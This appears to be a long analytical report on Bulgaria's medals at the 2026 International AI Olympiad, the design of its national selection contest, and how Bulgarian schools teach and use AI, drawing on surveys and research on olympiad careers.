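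Half of all contestants win a medal, so eight average contestants would be expected to win four: about two bronzes, one or two silvers and, in two years out of three, a gold. Bulgaria won three medals, slightly fewer than average and far fewer than Romania's eight.

In its first official appearance, Moldova won the same medals as Bulgaria with only three students. Bulgaria's best three students did exactly as well as Moldova's three, but Bulgaria also sent students from further down its own ranking, which usually lowers a country's share of medallists.

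The result was also modest compared with Bulgaria's other teams. Дума's *Българчета спечелиха 103 медала по науки тази година* (2026) reported 40 medals from the nine main international science olympiads in 2026. If the nine include AI, as the nine teams at the June flag ceremony did, Bulgaria won an average of 4.6 medals at each of the other eight. The AI team was twice the size of the informatics team. However, Bulgaria has decades of experience in some of the other subjects and had held only one national AI competition.

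### Why three years do not make a trend

Bulgaria won three medals in 2024 and three in 2026, with silver replacing gold, but the medals were for different things.

| | 2024, Burgas | 2025, Beijing | 2026, Astana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won medals | Teams of up to four | Individuals | Individuals |
| What earned them | Scientific and practical rounds, each with its own medals | Total from two individual days | Total from two individual days |
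| Size of the field | 41 teams | About 285 students | About 470 students |
| Bulgaria's medals | 1 gold, 2 bronze | Unclear | 1 silver, 2 bronze |

BTA's *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad* reported that both Bulgarian teams won bronze in the 2024 scientific round and that Bulgaria won gold in the practical round. Bulgarian National Radio's *Three medals for the Bulgarian teams at the first International Olympiad* put one of the bronzes in the practical round. BTA is more likely to be right, because it reported that ten teams won bronze in the scientific round, and the teams it listed add up to ten only if both Bulgarian teams are counted.

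All eight Bulgarian students therefore probably received a bronze medal in 2024, and four of them also received a gold. Bulgaria's total fell from twelve to three if every student's medal is counted, but stayed at three if each team award is counted once. Neither comparison is sound, because a team medal does not show how good each member was. One excellent student can lift three weaker teammates to a bronze, whereas in an individual contest the same four students might win one gold and nothing else.

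Bulgaria's 2024 gold came from the round in which teams made images and video for a pop song. That round is now the Team Challenge, which awards no medals, so the gold has no equivalent in 2026. The three individual medals won in Astana in 2026 are most comparable to the two team bronzes from the 2024 scientific round.

The Beijing olympiad had the same kind of medals as Astana, so it would be the most useful comparison, but Bulgaria's exact result in Beijing is hard to establish. Bulgaria was outside the top ten countries in a ranking by medals. Sweden came tenth with one gold and four bronzes, so Bulgaria won at most one gold.

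Even with that number, the growth of the olympiad would complicate the comparison. The number of contestants rose by 64% in a year. About half of contestants win a medal, which is about 143 students in a field of 285, so the student in 150th place just misses one. If 185 more students enter the next year and 60 of them do better than that student, the same performance places 210th out of 470, which is within the top 235 and earns a bronze. Students from newer countries tend to have less training, so medals probably became somewhat easier for established countries to win.

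### What the medals reveal about the new selection

It is tempting to judge the new national competition by its team's three medals. A rough calculation shows why this would be a mistake.

If each of eight students had a 50% chance of a medal, like an average contestant, and their results were independent, the team would win three or fewer medals in 36% of years. Bulgaria's result is therefore consistent with either an average team that was a little unlucky or a weaker team that wasn't unlucky.

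If a better selection method raised each student's chance to 60%, a large improvement, the better-chosen team would win more medals than the other in a single year only 56% of the time. It would win fewer about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the teams would tie. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, Bulgaria would need to use each method at about 48 olympiads.

The real effect of selection is probably smaller than this. Any sensible method would find the strongest few students, so a better method mostly changes who gets the last places on the team. If it replaces a student who has a 30% chance of a medal with one who has a 50% chance, the team gains an average of 0.2 medals a year, or one every five years.

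Medals also depend on the training that follows selection, and the July home round gave the students more time to learn. Excellent selection followed by weak training could produce the same three medals as weak selection followed by excellent training. Results also depend on who is eligible that year, since a small country may have two or three exceptional students one year and none the next.

The commission can judge its selection tests better by comparing the eight students' test rankings with their olympiad scores than by counting medals. It should have the scores from Astana, since under the 2025 rules each team leader received them after the contest. If the students who did best in the tests also did best at the olympiad, the tests probably measured the right skills. If the order was very different for several years, the commission would have a reason to change the tasks. Eight students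 are too few for a firm conclusion in one year, and nobody can know how the students ranked ninth to sixteenth would have done at the olympiad.

### Regional olympiads as practice

Kazakhstan's results show how much the order can change in three weeks. Four of its students competed online at the first Central European Olympiad in AI, which ran from 14 to 19 July in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Korzhumbayev (2026), in *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad*, lists their medals:

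| Student | Cluj-Napoca, July | Astana, August |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Kanabek | Gold | Silver |
| Dauzhan Beketov | Silver | Gold, second overall |
| Islamnur Khusainov | Silver | Bronze |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Bronze | Gold |

Isatai, who had the lowest medal in July, won gold in August, while Kanabek, the July gold medallist, did not. Some change was to be expected, since the two contests had different tasks and opponents. But a country choosing its best two students for Astana by the July results would have taken Kanabek and one of the silver medallists, and left out Isatai.

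It is unclear whether Bulgaria took part in any regional AI olympiad in 2026. Besides the olympiad in Cluj-Napoca, IOAI (2026) listed an online contest for northern Eurasia in early May and an Asia-Pacific olympiad on 13 June. The general regulations (IOAI, 2025) allow regional olympiads to admit guest teams from outside the region. The first regional olympiads, in 2024/2025, were online and open to every country.

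Entering one would give Bulgaria's students another long contest with unfamiliar tasks at little cost. An online contest in May could include the whole extended team and serve as a third selection test, set and marked by people outside the commission. Neighbouring Serbia will host a suitable contest, the first European olympiad, in 2027. The date will matter because the next international olympiad, in Singapore, starts on 4 July, four weeks earlier than the one in Astana did.

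## Whom the competition reaches and what it can achieve

Winning medals is not among the national competition's official aims. The regulation by МОН lists four aims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Aim | Evidence that would show success | What is public for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to show ability in AI | Entrants from many regions and kinds of school, including students with no earlier contest results | More than 100 finalists, but no breakdown |
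| Use of research methods | Tasks with several workable solutions, and code in which students test one idea against another | General topics only |
| Encouragement of students and teachers | Students who return and do better, and schools that start an AI club after entering | No figures |
| Motivation to work with modern technology | Entrants who are still building models a year later, compared with similar students who did not enter | No figures |

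The ministry could easily collect much of this information by adding a question to the declaration that every entrant hands in, asking whether the student learned machine learning at school, in a club, from a parent or through an online course.

The aim about research methods is harder to check because it depends on the tasks. If a task provides a finished model and students only adjust one setting, a high score mostly shows patience. If students have to work out why a model fails and choose what to try next, their code will show some modest research.

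### The students whose schools are known

Without a list of finalists, the best evidence of whom the competition reaches is the five students who won awards in Astana. Each came from a different town, and four were in grade 12. Three attended mathematics high schools and two attended vocational schools. All five have the masculine form of a Bulgarian surname, so they are presumably boys.

By contrast, the 2024 team was chosen without an open contest. Three of its eight members came from one school in Plovdiv, and at least two were girls. Five award winners are too few to show whether the open test spread the places more widely across the country or reduced the share of girls. If a quarter of the strongest candidates were girls, all five winners would be boys 24% of the time by chance alone, compared with 3% of the time if half were girls.

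According to a short announcement from the Moscow city news agency, the 60 finalists of Russia's 2026 national AI olympiad included two girls, one of whom won a prize. Moscow had 14 finalists, St Petersburg six, and the Moscow region and Tatarstan five each, together making up half the total. The overall winner came from a lyceum in the Penza region. An anonymous summary of Bulgaria's results could also include the finalists' sex, region and type of school.

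In *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels* (2010), the economists Glenn Ellison and Ashley Swanson found that the top boys in the American Mathematics Competitions came from a variety of schools, while almost all the top girls came from a very small group of elite schools. This suggests that many girls at other schools had the ability to reach that level but never did. If Bulgaria's few female finalists turned out to come from two or three schools, the ministry would have a reason to look for talented girls at other schools.

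### Does the contest mainly find students of the mathematics high schools?

Three of the five award winners fit this description. The other two are only partial exceptions, since one attends a school that specialises in programming and the other a school of electronics and chemical technologies. None of the five attends an ordinary secondary school or a language high school.

One explanation is that the contest requires skills that most schools don't teach. Iliyan Yordanov, who leads the national informatics team, told Аз-буки that schools teach what informatics contests require only at a very basic level or not at all. He said that contestants have to go through a training circle, and that most circles are unfortunately private. He attended circles at the mathematics high school in Varna after a parent suggested it. AI contestants need much of the same programming, plus machine learning.

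Another explanation is that mathematics high schools admit the strongest students in the first place. The one in Burgas usually has the highest minimum admission score in the city. A list of winners' schools therefore cannot show whether a school taught its students well or admitted students who would have done well anywhere.

Defenders of the contest can reasonably argue that the final should be narrow, because it has to find eight students who can build neural networks under time pressure, and an easier exam would give the best 30 students nearly the same score. The argument is weaker for the competition as a whole, because none of its four aims is about choosing a team and a hard exam is fair only if students had somewhere to learn the material. The online round could test reasoning about data with little or no Python, and the commission could offer a free online course to everyone who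 passed it. The course would mainly help students who planned to enter again, since three weeks before the final would be too late for a beginner to start.

The gap between schools could also grow. The ministry has proposed turning the mathematics high schools into specialised schools that admit students from grade 5. Milena Andonova, the director of the Burgas school, supports the idea because teachers could find talented children sooner and develop their talent for longer. She expects the schools to keep places for students who apply after grade 7, so that those who discover a talent later could still get in. But a child who enters at 11 would have three more years of specialised lessons than one who enters at 14.

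Free AI clubs outside these schools would be a sensible counterweight. The ministry already supports similar groups through its programme for arts and sport, including two football groups of 12 children each at the primary school in the village of Gradets. An AI club of that size could meet in a school computer room, with a local teacher present and a university student teaching by video.

### Using AI and building it

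Two projects by Kaloyan Anastasov, a twelfth-grader at a technology school in Sofia, show the difference between using AI and building it. For Diagnosify, Anastasov spent about a year collecting medical data and training models to recognise signs of more than ten conditions, including pneumonia on an X-ray. For Stryama, Anastasov connected a website to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude writes the code for whatever site a visitor describes. Both projects took skill, but the national competition tests model training, which only Diagnosify involved.

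Of the Bulgarian students surveyed, 94.7% already used AI for learning purposes (widely reported as 95%), and 47.6% did so every day or several times a week (Fakti.bg, 2026). The phrase "for learning purposes" is broad enough to cover both a student who once asked a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and one who hands in chatbot-written essays every week.

The Bulgarian association of software companies, BASSCOM, ran the survey for МОН. It collected answers from 10,038 students at 62 schools in 25 of the country's 28 regions between December 2025 and February 2026. Students reported their own behaviour, and participation was voluntary. The final report therefore warns that the sample does not represent all Bulgarian schools, and that keener schools and students may have been more likely to take part. The large sample makes random error small but doesn't correct for this self-selection. AI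 use is probably very common throughout the country, but the exact figure applies only to the students who answered.

Сега's *Само 6,5% от учениците са се научили как да ползват ИИ* (2026) reports that 56% of the students had learned to use AI entirely by themselves, while 6.5% had learned at school.

The competition's fourth aim is to motivate students to work with modern technology. If that means getting them to use AI, nearly all of those surveyed were already doing so before the final. The competition can add something only if it moves some of them from using models to building them. It is unclear how many Bulgarian students have ever trained a model, and the ministry would need that number to know whether the competition was changing it.

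### What schools teach about AI

Most AI activity in Bulgarian schools involves using the technology. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Bulgarian School Education* (2025) draws on interviews and existing studies that its team gathered between April and June 2025. It found many local initiatives, but too little training for teachers, a need to add AI skills to the curriculum, and worse access for students in villages and marginalised communities.

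Its main examples of AI for students are chatbots that explain lessons or help with homework, language-learning apps and a careers adviser built on ChatGPT. A few examples come closer to having students build AI themselves. An education centre called Технократи teaches robotics and programming, and runs practical challenges with hydrogen-powered cars for grades 8 to 12. A student who programs a robot learns skills that are useful in the competition, but does not necessarily train a model.

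Teachers' knowledge is also mostly about tools. The World Bank report states that over 70% of teachers in a national survey were familiar with applications of AI. The original study (Kurshumova, 2024, in *Educational Horizons*) covered 1,463 teachers, and its figure of 70.3% includes those who were only "somewhat familiar". The best-known application was ChatGPT, which a teacher can know well without being able to explain why a model overfits.

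The BASSCOM survey for МОН had similar results. The 1,767 teachers surveyed rated their knowledge of AI at 4.20 out of 5 on average, but their use of it in teaching at 3.62. They most often used it to write exercises and plan lessons. Just under half agreed that they set creative projects in which students could use AI, and a similar share agreed that they showed students how to check its output. Teachers with up to five years' experience rated their use of AI in teaching at 3.83, compared with 3.39 for those with more than 20.

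Government policy also began with the use of AI. МОН (2024) drew up guidelines that explain what AI and large language models are, which tools exist, and what risks they bring for schools. The guidelines are not binding, according to Аз-буки. That year, a pilot project with Google brought tools such as its Gemini model to more than 200 schools. The ministry has since proposed a framework for AI literacy and changes to the curriculum. It is unclear how much of either covers building models.

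Schools may get equipment for AI lessons before they can offer them. According to the BASSCOM report, money from Bulgaria's recovery plan is paying for school computers powerful enough to train neural networks. That would remove one obstacle to practical work, but schools also need people who can teach it. Some schools have started offering AI courses. School No. 68 in Sofia, for example, has a science specialisation in biotechnology and AI, although it is not a mathematics high school.

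Ready-made lessons could reach many more students. Telerik Academy, which runs technology courses for school students, has a platform called Буки that gives teachers complete lesson plans, presentations and exercises on current topics. In 2025/2026, more than 250 schools in over 130 towns and villages used it with 29,000 students. If the commission released its old tasks, a platform like this could turn them into lessons for teachers who have never trained a model.

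### What olympiads do for the people who take part

Even the AI olympiad's first contestants are too young to show what it does for a career. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule matched the scores of 4,711 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 with their later doctorates, publications and citations. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. A contestant who scored ten points more than another would be expected to have about 30% more publications and 55% more citations.

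This shows that a two-day exam taken at 17 can predict research decades later, but not that the olympiad caused the research, because students who are very good at mathematics tend to do well at both. Agarwal and Gaule tested one possible cause, the medal itself, by comparing contestants who scored just above and just below a medal cut-off. These students are almost equally good, so a large difference in their careers would suggest that the medal had helped. The researchers found no clear sign of this.

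Awards seem to matter more at a lower level. *Success Spills Over*, a working paper by the economist Diana Moreira, makes the same kind of comparison in Brazil's mathematics olympiad for schools, which has millions of entrants. Students who narrowly won an honourable mention did better in their later education than those who narrowly missed one, and their classmates did better too.

These findings are compatible, because students at the international olympiad, their teachers and universities already know that they are good at mathematics, whereas for a student at an ordinary school an honourable mention may be the first sign of their ability. If this holds in Bulgaria, the certificates for the top three in each grade could make a difference to more students than the medals from Astana, especially eighth- and ninth-graders at schools that have never sent anyone to an olympiad. The ministry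 would extend this benefit by also giving certificates to good students who miss the final.

### How Bulgaria could test its own contest

The cut-off for the final allows a similar comparison. Students ranked 91st to 120th in the online round went to the final in Plovdiv and those ranked 121st to 150th did not, but the two groups probably differed little in ability. The ministry could ask both groups a year later whether they were still building models.

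Suppose the outcome occurred in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. That would be a large effect, but with 30 students in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The ministry would need about 94 students in each group to have an 80% probability of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standards. It could reach that number by combining a little over three years of results.

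Cheating could distort the comparison. If some students scored just above the cutoff with a chatbot's help, the first group would include people with less skill and perhaps less interest, and the trip to Plovdiv would look less useful than it was. Supervising the online round would make both the ranking and the follow-up more reliable. The ministry would also have to ask students for permission to contact them later.

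### Where talented students end up

The mathematics contestants' achievements depended on more than talent. Agarwal and Gaule compared people with the same olympiad score and found that those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Contestants from middle-income countries, which included Bulgaria at the time, also produced less. Some of the research these contestants did not produce was probably never done by anyone else.

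Moving abroad is one way for a student to avoid this loss. Agarwal, Gaule, Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith studied olympiad medallists' careers in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2023). Those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their teenage scores. Selection may still explain part of this gap, since American universities consider much more than olympiad scores when admitting students.

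A medal helps a student get into a foreign university, so a successful contest could lead the students it finds to leave Bulgaria sooner. Students' plans vary. Anastasov intends to study in Bulgaria and work in AI, while a Burgas eleventh-grader who won a European translation contest was considering engineering in Germany, Austria or the Netherlands.

Bulgaria can still benefit from some of the students who leave. Radostin Cholakov helped train Bulgaria's 2024 team just before going to Stanford, and former contestants abroad can still write tasks or teach online. The ministry could keep in touch with them at almost no cost. Preventing students from leaving would be neither possible nor fair, but Bulgaria can give them better reasons to stay or return. Two examples are INSAIT, the institute that developed the Bulgarian language model BgGPT, and the "AI factory", a centre with large computing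 resources that Bulgaria is building in Sofia.

### Finding talent and creating it

A contest can identify students who already have the skills, and it can also lead students to learn things they would not have learned otherwise. The BASSCOM report does not distinguish between these effects when it cites Bulgaria's 2024 olympiad medals as an example of good preparation in mathematics and science. The eight students on that team had exceptional records before they started training. Their medals show that Bulgaria has some excellent students, but provide little evidence about what a typical school teaches.

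Schools can create a great deal of talent. In *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement?* (2016), Ellison and Swanson compared American high schools with similar students and found that some produced far more top scorers in mathematics contests than others. These gaps lasted for years and did not seem to come mainly from differences between the students. Many students at the less successful schools could probably have reached a high level with better teaching.

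The national competition itself teaches a small number of students intensively. Sixteen students train for up to 15 days and eight of them for 10 more, which makes 320 student-days at most. One 40-minute lesson for each of the 29,000 students on Буки would provide about ten times as much teaching, assuming a training day lasts six hours. Such a lesson could persuade a few hundred students to try the online round, and their preparation for it might be the competition's largest effect on learning.

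Findings about mathematics contests probably apply in part to AI, since both kinds of contest reward abstract thinking and persistence. Scores at the AI olympiad are therefore likely to predict later work to some extent, but the strength of the link is harder to guess because AI tools change quickly. A student who mastered the tools of 2020 would have had to learn many new ones by 2026, whereas mathematics problems from 1990 still make good practice. Publications are also a worse measure of success in AI than in mathematics, because companies do much of the leading AI research and keep some of it secret. A follow-up of Bulgaria's contestants should count the models and software they release and the companies they start, as well as their papers.

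Working in a poorer country may be a greater disadvantage in AI than in mathematics. A mathematician can do important work with a pen and a good library, but training large models requires expensive computers. Bulgaria could reduce this disadvantage by giving free computing time at the AI factory to former members of the extended team, including the eight who did not make the final team.
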